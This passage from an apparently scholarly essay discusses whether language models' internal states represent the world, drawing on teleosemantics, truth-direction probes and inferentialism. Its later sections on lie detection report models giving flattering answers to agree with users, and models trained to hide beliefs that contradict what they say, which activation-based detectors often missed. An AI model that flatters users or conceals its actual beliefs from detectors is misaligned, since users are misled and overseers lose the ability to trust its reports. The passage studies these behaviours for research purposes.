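H is uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. Suppose that, out of 100 moments, the frog has a fly in view at 40, a bee at 10 and nothing at 50, and that the state occurs whenever either insect is there. The uncertainty about whether a fly-or-bee is present is 1 bit, and the state removes all of it, so the state carries 1 bit about flies-or-bees. The uncertainty about whether a fly is present is 0.97 bits. When the state occurs, the chance of a fly is 80 percent, which leaves 0.72 bits, and when it doesn't occur, no uncertainty is left. The state occurs half the time, so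 the average uncertainty left is 0.36 bits, and the state carries 0.61 bits about flies. If a state were about whatever it carries the most information about, this one would be about flies-or-bees, and the frog would never be wrong, even when the insect was a bee.

The problem also affects research on neural networks. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpretability (the study of what happens inside such networks), borrows the example of someone who sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. Suppose a direction in a network becomes active for horses and also for some cows at night. Researchers who look for correlations may conclude that the direction represents "horse or cow at night". The dialogue points out that the direction may represent only horses, and that the network may be mistaking some cows for horses.

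One response is to specify how a system can read its own states. *Use and usability* (2026) considers counting only information that a linear formula can extract. A state would then misrepresent wherever the best linear formula makes a mistake. If the probe for the five cities were the best linear formula, the vector for Rome would misrepresent Rome as six degrees farther north than it is. But this assumes that the vector is about latitude, and allowing another kind of formula could change whether the vector misrepresents Rome.

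### What a state was selected to do

The more common response starts from the idea of a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive, while the noise didn't help them. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping is failing at it even if no one judges that it is.

Theories that apply this idea to representation are called teleosemantic. On such a theory, the frog's state is about flies if frogs have it because it helped their ancestors catch flies. When a bee sets it off, it misrepresents the bee as a fly. The history doesn't have to be biological. Williams takes from Shea three processes that can give a system's behaviour a standard of success: natural selection, an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Training a language model is an example of learning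 from feedback.

Teleosemantic theories agree that history matters, but they differ on whether a frog's or toad's state represents a dark speck or food. On the view Williams takes from Shea, a frog succeeds only if it catches something nutritious, because catching food is why snapping at little black flying things has persisted. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a view of Karen Neander's on which a toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects, including bees. For a language model, the corresponding choice is between the words it receives and the things those words are about.

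### Three tests and a wrong verb

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for a network. She divides the network at one layer. The part below turns a text into an activation vector, and the part above turns that vector into an output. The vectors at that layer represent a property if they pass three tests:

1. **Information.** The vectors carry information about the property.
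2. **Use.** The network uses this information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** A vector can be wrong about the property for a particular text.

Harding includes the test for misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. In one of her examples, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the suggested explanation is that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

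Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could test for such an error with singular and plural verbs. In "The key to the cabinets is", the verb has to agree with "key", not with the nearer noun "cabinets". The test has four steps:

1. Fit a probe that reads from the vectors whether the subject is singular or plural, and check it on new sentences.
2. Erase this information from the vectors and check that the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. Experiments have found that erasing it does impair agreement.
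3. Find a sentence that the model gets wrong, for example by continuing "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and see what the probe reads.
4. If the probe reads "plural", shift the vector until it reads "singular", leave the rest of the vector alone, and see whether the model now produces "is".

The result helps to locate the mistake:

| Probe's reading | Verb after the correction | Likely explanation |
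|---|---|---|
| plural | "is" | The vector was wrong about the subject, and this caused the wrong verb |
| plural | "are" | Something else caused the wrong verb, or the model doesn't use what the probe reads |
| singular | (nothing to correct) | The vector was right, and the mistake arose elsewhere |

Even the result in the top row doesn't establish misrepresentation by itself. The vector might have been about the number of the nearest noun, in which case "plural" was correct, and the correction would have had the same effect. Millière and Buckner accept that the test needs a theory to supply the standard of correctness, and here the training history can supply it. Verbs in the training text mostly agree with their subjects, so a state that tracks the subject's number improves the model's predictions even when another noun comes between subject and verb. Pretraining alone can therefore give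 a state the function of tracking the subject's number, but only because grammatical number is a feature of text.

Harding sets the standard by stipulating a task, defined as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is, rather than deriving the standard from history. This makes the tests practical, but two researchers who stipulate different tasks could reach different conclusions about the same vector.

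Yetman would drop the test for misrepresentation. A driver who stays on the highways can rely on a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else, while an accurate map misleads people who hold it the wrong way round. Yetman infers that accuracy and error don't explain success and failure by themselves, since the way a system uses the representation also matters. That is correct, but a theory of content still has to explain why the first map is wrong about the side streets.

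### Does training reward truth?

The main argument about language models applies the idea of selected function to the two stages of training:

1. An internal state represents something in the world only if it has the function of tracking it.
2. A model's states get their functions from whatever led training to produce or keep them.
3. Pretraining rewards likely words, whether or not they make a true statement.
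4. So pretraining gives no state the function of tracking the world.
5. Post-training on human judgements rewards some answers because they are true.
6. So post-training can give a state that function.

Williams supports much of this argument with an example in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people keep writing "Warsaw". Suppose two models trained before the move both answer "Warsaw". One has had only pretraining, so its answer is still a success, because "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word. The other has also had post-training that rewarded true answers, so its answer is now a failure. Even if the states behind the two answers consisted of the same numbers, they could therefore differ in content, and one could be false while the other was not.

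The most doubtful premise is that human judgements reward truth, because raters reward what they believe to be true. If they hadn't heard about the move, they would approve "Warsaw" and mark down "Kraków". In the common method that Williams describes, the raters' choices train a separate network, the reward model, which then scores the language model's answers in their place. The facts therefore affect the language model only through the raters' beliefs and then the reward model's scores. This raises the disjunction problem again, since we could say that training selects for truth, for whatever looks true to the raters, or for whatever scores well.

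A defender can reply that raters usually approve an answer because it is true, just as frogs usually catch flies by snapping at dark specks. But the same can be said of pretraining, since people usually write "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital. Human ratings also don't penalise a falsehood that every rater believes, much as pretraining doesn't penalise a likely one.

In post-training, someone reads the model's own answer, compares its meaning with what they know about Poland, and can look the matter up, whereas in pretraining an automatic procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that came next. It is therefore still more plausible that post-training rewards truth than that pretraining does, but the difference is less sharp than the argument implies.

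In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant offers another way to understand the judgements. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers construct, and does not directly represent the world. On this view, post-training could just change which texts count as appropriate. Ruyant asks what the whole model represents, in the sense in which scientists' models represent things, so his view allows that some of its internal states are about Poland.

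Jerry Fodor proposed a solution to the disjunction problem that doesn't rely on history. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a painted mule can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras cause that thought. The link with mules depends on the link with zebras and not the other way round, so the thought is about zebras.

Fodor's test, applied to a model's state for the Polish capital, seems to imply that the state is about text. If people started writing "Kraków" although the capital was still Warsaw, a model trained on their text would name Kraków. If the capital moved and people went on writing "Warsaw", the model would name Warsaw. So the model's link with the capital depends on its link with the text, and not the reverse. But similar reasoning would imply that a person's thought of a zebra is about a pattern of light on the retina, because zebras affect the thought only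 through such patterns. Whatever reason Fodor has for saying that the thought is about the zebra might also apply to the model's state, which would then be about Poland rather than the text.

### Meaning of its own

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a model's vectors have meaning of their own or only the meaning people read into them. On their account, a state has meaning of its own if it carries information about something in the world, has the function of doing so, and guides the system because it carries that information.

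"Do Language Models Picture the World?" argues that language models' internal states easily meet the requirement of carrying information about the world. Text carries traces of the world because people living in it wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, but their thoughts are still about it.

*Do Language Models Picture the World?* explains the function of internal states mainly through post-training. In its hypothetical example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more truthful one. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. Internal states that help produce true answers survive because of the information they carry. The model can still give false answers after training, since a state can fail to perform its function.

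The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model's internal states have content, when pretraining gives language models most of their abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate, since many simple animals have meaningful internal states and a complex system might produce impressive results without having any.

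This answers Grindrod's objection, but it is unclear which states post-training selects. The method in their example limits how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. A latitude direction from pretraining might survive because it helped the model give true answers, or because nothing pushed the model to change it. Post-training has given it a new function only in the first case. Researchers could test this by post-training two copies of a model, one on the truth of its answers about places and the other only on its politeness. If the first copy came to rely more on the latitude direction than the second, that would be evidence of selection for truth.

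Relying on history also means that two otherwise identical models can differ in whether their states represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting numbers happen to exactly match those of a fully trained one. It would give the same answers, and every probe and intervention would produce the same results. They accept that its states would still represent nothing, because no training selected them. If this is right, even a perfect version of the verb experiment could not show that a vector was false, because the result would be the same in a model whose vectors were neither true nor false.

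A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* rejects the appeal to history and explains error as failed prediction. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse expects to see a horse when they shine a torch on it, and is wrong. On this account, a Swamp LLM can make mistakes. But a model that has only been pretrained predicts text, so a state that leads it to write "Warsaw" would still count as correct after Poland's capital moved.

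### Tracking the world as a means to prediction

A model's internal state could acquire the function of tracking the world even if pretraining rewards only prediction. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, yet the frog's state can have the function of tracking flies, because eating flies helps the frog survive and reproduce. Tracking the world could likewise help a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose next word is easier to predict for a system with some grasp of physics.

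Coelho Mollo and Millière support the idea with an argument about efficiency. There are far more ways to state facts than there are facts. Suppose a text states the capitals of 200 countries in 50 different wordings each. Memorising every sentence would take 10,000 entries, whereas storing the 200 capitals and 50 wordings separately would take 250. Training should favour the compact solution, which separates the facts from the ways of stating them.

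The argument from compactness explains why a model might store one entry pairing Poland with Warsaw instead of fifty sentences, but it doesn't determine whether that entry is about the facts or about what people write. The entry saves just as much space either way. If most writers share a mistake, the entry that best predicts their text contains the mistake.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT. They argue that training selected its internal board because tracking the state of the game helped it predict legal moves. But the network could track only what the listed moves implied under the rules, since there was no physical board or disc. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are "essentially a kind of language", in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. In a later post on the *Brains Blog*, Coelho Mollo and Millière put the case for pretraining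 more tentatively and say it is most plausible in formally constrained domains.

If a pretrained model did track capitals as a means of predicting text, an internal state could be false even when the output succeeded. After Poland's move, the state would be wrong about the capital, but "Warsaw" would still be the best prediction. The verb experiment would not detect this error, because changing the state to "Kraków" would make the model's predictions worse.

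### Answers that a program can check

Many current models also have post-training in which a program checks the answers. It might compare a calculation with the known result, or run the model's code against a set of tests. A human rater may approve code that looks right but doesn't work, but such code is less likely to pass a test that runs it. This removes much of the worry that training selects for whatever people find convincing.

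For most facts about the world, however, training with automatic checks changes little. A program can't calculate which city is the capital of Poland. It can only compare the model's answer with a list that someone has compiled. If Poland moved its capital and the list still had "Warsaw", the program would reward a false answer. Even code can pass its tests without working properly. If the tests never include an empty file, training can't distinguish a state that tracks whether the program works from one that tracks whether it works on non-empty files.

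Rewarding the final answer also doesn't determine what the steps towards it represent. Models trained to write out their reasoning usually do better on difficult problems, but Millière and Buckner report that the content of this reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right. In some experiments, models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. These findings concern written reasoning, not activation vectors, but they show that a model can reach a correct answer without meaningful steps.

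Training on actions connects a model's states to the world more directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and records of movements together. Some of these models' states survive training because they help the robot bring about a particular result. If training depends on whether the robot picks up a cup, a state that misplaces the cup can cause the robot to fail, regardless of what people have written about the cup. Receiving images would not be enough to create this connection. CLIP, an earlier model that learned to match pictures with captions, was rewarded only for correct matches.

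### Five conditions and a truth-condition

Goldstein and Levinstein make a broader case that doesn't depend on a single theory of content. They argue that the activations of language models refer to things in the world and have truth-conditions, and they support this by testing the models against five conditions from different theories:

| Condition | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|
| The states carry information | Probes can read the Othello board from a network's activations |
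| They cause behaviour | Changing those activations changes the predicted moves |
| They take part in reasoning of a familiar kind | GPT-4 judges whether an object is a mop much as people do |
| Their structure matches the world's | GPT-3 can work out some directions and colours from examples of others |
| A selection process produced them | Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors |

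In the mop study, Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about home-made objects. Its answers, like people's, depended more on an object's physical structure and how someone used it than on what its maker had intended. Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3 on directions, using grids of zeros with a single 1. After examples with the 1 in the north or east, the model could correctly describe the position of a 1 in the south or west. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual direction words no longer fitted.

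This evidence comes from several systems. The Othello results concern a small network trained on one game, while the studies of mops and directions used only what GPT-4 and GPT-3 wrote. Goldstein and Levinstein do not identify a single internal state that meets all five conditions in a model trained on ordinary text. The conditions can also be met in part, and they admit that even robot vacuum cleaners may satisfy some of them to some degree.

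The condition on selection is the weakest part of their case. They compare training to evolution, which is fair in that both processes keep what works. But on their account, a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing prediction errors, so its function is to predict text. To derive truth-conditions about the world, they also need the claim that training selected for tracking the world as a means to prediction.

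All five conditions are compatible with a state having the content "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" or the content "people write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland". These have different truth-conditions, because only the first becomes false when the capital moves. A state that carries information about Poland's capital also carries information about what people write about it, and it could cause the answer "Warsaw" whichever of the two it represents. Structure alone doesn't determine what a state refers to either, as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge.

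The right content may also be neither of these. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest on the *Brains Blog* that, because language models have an unusual training history, their states may have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts. A state that researchers label "capital of" might track some mixture of official status, size and fame that no word expresses. It could still be true or false, but we couldn't tell which by checking an atlas.

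## Whether a model marks a described situation as true

A state inside a language model could mean that Warsaw is the capital of Poland without the model treating that as true. Someone reading a novel in which the Polish government sits in Kraków can picture that arrangement in detail without being misled about Poland, because they keep what the novel describes separate from what is true. A model might make a similar distinction internally, or it might represent situations without marking any of them as true.

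A picture can't supply the difference because, for Wittgenstein, depicting a situation is not yet asserting it (4.022), and no picture is true a priori (2.225). Asserting a sentence also doesn't change what it depicts, since its sense is what we assert (4.064). So if a model treats some situations as true, something besides the arrangement of the picture's elements has to record this. A court clerk might similarly put a green card beside the toys once the jury has accepted an account. The card would be wrong if the jury made a mistake, and a mark inside a model could also be wrong.

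### Finding a truth direction

Most researchers look for such a mark in the form of a direction among the activation vectors. They give the model sentences whose truth they know and record the vector at the end of each one, where the model has processed the whole sentence. In the simplest method, they average the vectors for the true sentences, do the same for the false ones, and subtract one average from the other. Here is an invented model with two numbers per vector:

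| Sentence | True? | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (4, 2) | 28 |
| Lima is in Peru | yes | (2, 0) | 12 |
| Paris is in Peru | no | (−2, −1) | −14 |
| Lima is in France | no | (−4, −1) | −26 |

The vectors for true sentences average (3, 1) and those for false ones average (−3, −1), so the "truth direction", the difference between the averages, is (6, 2). A sentence's score is 6 times the first number in its vector plus 2 times the second, and the probe classifies the sentence as true if the score is positive. If "Cairo is in Egypt" has the vector (3, 2), it scores 22 and is classified as true.

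*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes two early versions of this search. Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and trained small neural networks (probes) to classify them as true or false from the internal states of OPT, a model from Meta. They trained on five topics at a time and tested on the sixth. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, the probes were right about 69 to 88 percent of the time on the held-out topics.

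Burns and colleagues (2022) did without labels. They paired each sentence with its negation and trained a probe to give each member of the pair a number between 0 and 1, written p⁺ and p⁻, so as to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term is lowest when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80 percent and slightly higher than those of the models' own answers.

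Marks and Tegmark (2024) used plainer statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", along with negated and joined versions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that Marks and Tegmark chose which states to probe by swapping activations to find the ones that influenced the model's output. The directions they found in those states carried over to other topics and sentence structures.

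### Other properties that fit the labels

Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained almost no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore turned sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" and tested the probes again. The table gives the percentage of statements the probes classified correctly; guessing would give about 50%.

| Layer of the model | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
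|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83 | 41 | 53 |
| Fourth from last | 82 | 37 | 57 |
| Eighth from last | 81 | 37 | 60 |

For the last column, the training data included the original version of every statement in the test, as well as 550 negated statements about companies. The probes still did only a little better than guessing.

The method without labels failed more completely, with an accuracy of 50 to 57 percent. At the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one, because it had learned to detect the word "not". Detecting negation satisfies the formula almost perfectly, since exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation.

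Better training sentences might remove this shortcut, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that others will remain. Researchers can label only statements that are clearly true or false, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and most claims in economics. Among the remaining statements, the true ones are nearly the same ones that are easy to verify online, commonly believed or accepted by scientists, so a probe that detected any of these properties would pass the test. Checking for consistency doesn't help much, because the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both also add up to 1.

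They add a story about a man who forecasts stock prices by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. The man's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle invests according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe might extract accurate verdicts from a model that does not use them.

### Four standards for a belief

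A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), sets out four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

Accuracy means the state should mostly match the truth on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Coherence means the state should be logically consistent and shouldn't depend on wording. The model should mark "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, because they describe the same situation. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't treat it as both even and not even.

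Uniformity requires that one way of reading the state work for every subject. If "true" lay at one end of a direction for cities and at the other end for numbers, the state would fail this requirement. Finally, the model must use the state to decide what to output. The uncle in the story did not use his nephew's forecasts in this way.

Herrmann and Levinstein think neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own, because the two early methods each relied on one of them and found something other than what the model marks as true.

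### What "not" does to a picture

Negation matters for a further reason if models picture situations. On Wittgenstein's view, "not" stands for nothing, so "Paris is not in Peru" depicts no extra object that "Paris is in Peru" leaves out. He holds that a denial gets its own sense by way of the sentence it denies (4.0641), and that denying it again restores the original (4.0621). A system that worked like this would put together the situation of Paris being in Peru and then reverse the condition for the sentence to be true. It could therefore record two different things:

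| Sentence | Does the pictured situation obtain? | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Peru | no | no |
| Paris is not in Peru | no | yes |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |

The two columns agree for sentences without "not", so a probe fitted only to those sentences can't separate the columns. Suppose the first number in the toy model records whether the pictured situation obtains, and the second whether the sentence is true. "Paris is not in Peru" might then have the vector (−3, 1), which scores −16. The probe would call this true sentence false, and it would systematically reverse the labels of other negated sentences too.

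Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored probes by AUROC, which is how often a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. Probes fitted to plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes scored close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and did well only from the middle layers onwards.

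The researchers also compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that follows the truth of the whole sentence. At layer 7 the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the other for about 10 percent. The two accounted for equal shares at layer 12, and after that the second accounted for more.

Poulis and colleagues suggest that the early layers capture surface features, not truth. The table is also consistent with the early layers recording whether the pictured situation obtains and the later ones processing "not", which would fit a picture theory well. But the early layers might only register that "Paris" and "France" often occur together. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would be a useful test, because the names often occur together but the situation does not obtain.

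Before post-training, some models mishandle "not" in their answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether negated statements about cities were true, before and after post-training. The scores below measure how far apart the true and false statements lie, in standard deviations. Zero means the model doesn't distinguish them, and a negative score means it reverses them. The highest possible score was 4.54.

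| Model | Probe, before post-training | Answers, before post-training | Answers, after training on example dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

A probe fitted to the negated statements separated true from false perfectly throughout. A probe fitted to simple statements, however, got the negated ones backwards before post-training, with scores of −1.28 and −1.43, and the right way round afterwards. Laubrock takes this to suggest that the early truth direction recorded whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the "not".

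He also copied vectors from the trained versions into the untrained ones. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's vectors transferred 82 percent of the improvement at layer 12, so training had changed how the model represents a negated statement. In Apertus, this never transferred more than 23 percent, and most of the change was in the words after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the negated statements perfectly before any post-training.

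### How far a truth direction carries

More capable models seem to have more consistent truth directions. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes worked on the negated statements for none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They attribute the earlier failures to the models, not the probes. On plain statements, the probes scored 1.0 in the trained Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 in a version with random weights, so the probes weren't creating the direction.

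They counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard. They also examined the 8B model at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched in the post-trained version, so a later layer might have given better results.

Probes generalize less well on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe fitted to lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one fitted to the longer lists scored 0.82. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement gave a truth direction almost at right angles to the original one, which is a serious failure of uniformity.

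Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes fitted to any one kind worked well on the others. Fiction makes this result harder to interpret. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is correct about *The Lord of the Rings*, yet no such journey took place. If one direction classifies both this sentence and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" as true, that direction doesn't mark which situations obtain. It may mark what is correct to say about the subject at hand. One could reply that the model treats the sentence about Frodo as a statement about the book, as most people do, in which case it is true.

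Suppositions raise the same difficulty. As Poulis and colleagues report, Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that adding a premise before a statement can change whether the probe classifies the statement as true. This change should occur if the model represents what is true under a supposition. To find out whether the model also represents the supposition separately from what it represents as actually true, researchers would need to read both from the model at once.

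The probes did much worse at detecting some kinds of lie. In one test, a user with an invented biography claimed expertise and gave a preferred answer, and the model sometimes dropped its original answer to agree. In another, true and false statements followed the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. On this second test, a probe for literal truth should therefore score near 0 and a probe for what the user expects near 1. Probes fitted to the other kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on both tests, so they tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectations cleanly.

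A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did well on each, which shows that a general direction exists. It is less clear whether the model uses it. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along different truth directions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. The model may therefore not use the general direction, even though that direction tracks truth accurately. Both effects were small, and the steering mostly strengthened answers that the model already favoured.

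Role-play tests the distinction between depicting and asserting more directly, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist makes claims that fit the character and not the world. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters. Many of the eight probes tested failed to pick out the falsehoods, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models merely told to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

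### Representing without believing

Even a mark that passed all these tests might not amount to belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant for the sake of argument that a model's states represent the world, and ask what would make some of them beliefs. They distinguish belief from imagining by its standard of correctness, which is truth. If you believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant and you aren't, your belief is defective simply because it is false, but nothing has gone wrong if you only imagine it.

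They argue that pretraining, which rewards only good predictions of text, does not set this standard for any state. A model might even learn to predict the text most easily by using a simplified picture of the world that is false in places. That picture would represent the world and misrepresent parts of it, but being false would not by itself make it defective. They think post-training can change this if it selects states for contributing to truthful answers.

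The earlier comparison with natural selection gives a reason to doubt the argument about pretraining. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people track the truth in many areas, although evolution favoured them only for leaving offspring. If tracking the truth only as a means to another end ruled out belief, that would seem to threaten human beliefs too. A defender of the argument could reply that people also correct each other for saying false things, which gives their beliefs a standard that evolution alone did not provide.

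The earlier worry that human judges reward whatever looks true to them also applies to the argument about post-training, and judges may reward agreement too. Ying and colleagues found that probes for other kinds of truth detected flattering lies better before post-training than after, scoring 0.74 against 0.62 in the 70B model. Post-training had made the difference between honest and flattering answers less like the difference between true and false statements. Hofweber and colleagues require only that post-training *can* select for truth, so this result doesn't refute them, but it shows that the usual kind of post-training doesn't simply strengthen a single mark of truth.

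Goldstein and Levinstein hold that belief also requires stable dispositions to act. Someone who believes a bridge is closed takes another road, warns a friend, and doesn't try to cross it just because a stranger asks about it in different words. They think the way language models play strategic games suggests such dispositions, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

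## Accounts on which meaning needs no inner picture

A printed encyclopedia has no beliefs or inner states, but its sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is about Warsaw and would become false if Poland moved its capital. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think a language model's words can likewise have meaning without an inner picture, though they disagree about where the meaning comes from. Others doubt that talk of inner representations explains much.

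### Postage stamps made of glass

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment assumes that meaning depends on links to objects. Many meaningful phrases, such as "perpetual motion machine" or "aphid-sized accordion", have no object to link to. Even an ordinary term like "postage stamp" doesn't seem to get its meaning from the stamps we have seen. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or sell stamps that exist only online, and we would still recognise them as stamps. Something is a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

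On this view, a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. For example, when credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because they already knew how payment relates to buying. Text can reveal such roles because people's concepts shape what they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces.

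The account still requires inner structure, but that structure has to match human concepts rather than the world. Piantadosi and Hill hold that we can find out what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, and they cite the study that compared the vectors for colour terms with how colours look.

Truth-conditions are hard to get from conceptual roles alone. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from the word "water". Yet "this glass contains water", said of a glass of H₂O, is true in our English and false in Twin Earth English. A language model could learn the same conceptual roles from either planet's books.

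Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference is an optional part of a concept's role and matters only for some words. They add that people revised what "water" refers to when they discovered that it is H₂O. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, deny that the discovery changed the word's meaning, since chemists found out what water already was. That seems right, and it limits Piantadosi and Hill's account. Relations among concepts may be enough for "prime number" and most of what matters about "postage stamp", but "water" and "Warsaw" also need a connection to something outside the network of concepts.

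Piantadosi and Hill draw on the philosopher Ned Block's version of the theory. Millière and Buckner add that Block questioned whether conceptual role is content or only helps to determine it. His version also connected concepts to sensory input and behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense.

### Habits and commitments

The philosopher Robert Brandom developed Sellars's view of meaning as inferential role into inferentialism, which treats inference as a social practice. Someone who says "this is an apple" commits herself to its being a fruit, and listeners keep score of her commitments and of what she is entitled to say. If she calls the apple red, she may not also call it green, so the exclusion between colours that troubled Wittgenstein becomes a rule about what a speaker may claim.

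In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models fit inferentialism well. Models learn from examples of use to infer "fruit" from "apple", without anyone programming in the premise that all apples are fruit. They also argue that models do not represent the world, because a model would repeat the error if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in its training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". This argument is weak, because a child who had only ever read doctored books would make the same mistake, and we would still conclude that she had thoughts about apples, though mistaken ones.

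The main objection comes from Brandom's own distinction between what people do and what they ought to do. A model that nearly always continues "An apple is a kind of" with "fruit" has a statistical habit. Occasionally writing "vegetable" makes the habit slightly less regular, but nothing in the habit itself makes "vegetable" a mistake.

Arai and Tsugawa reply that human feedback supplies the missing standard. The reward model, which stands in for the raters, learns to predict which of two answers they would prefer by minimising

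loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Arai and Tsugawa treat negative feedback as a sanction, like the corrections speakers give one another, and conclude that truth for a chatbot is a matter of consensus between the chatbot and those who judge it.

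Feedback gives the model's answers a standard, but a dog trained with treats also gets feedback, and it does not undertake commitments as a result. Brandom's speakers also keep track of one another's commitments and can ask for reasons. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models are rational in this sense, and whether they distinguish asserting something from other uses of language. Consensus is also an awkward standard for truth, because a mistake shared by every rater would count as correct. Brandom tries to avoid this by distinguishing what a community treats as correct from what is correct, but a reward model learns only from what raters treat as correct.

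Text-only models face a further difficulty, because Brandom's theory lets perception contribute to meaning. Seeing an apple, for example, can entitle someone to say that there is one. Arai and Tsugawa concede that models without any senses may fit only a stricter theory than Brandom's, one that leaves perception out. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise stresses that even inferentialism has to ground meaning in some interaction with the world.

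### Luke, the ants and Peano

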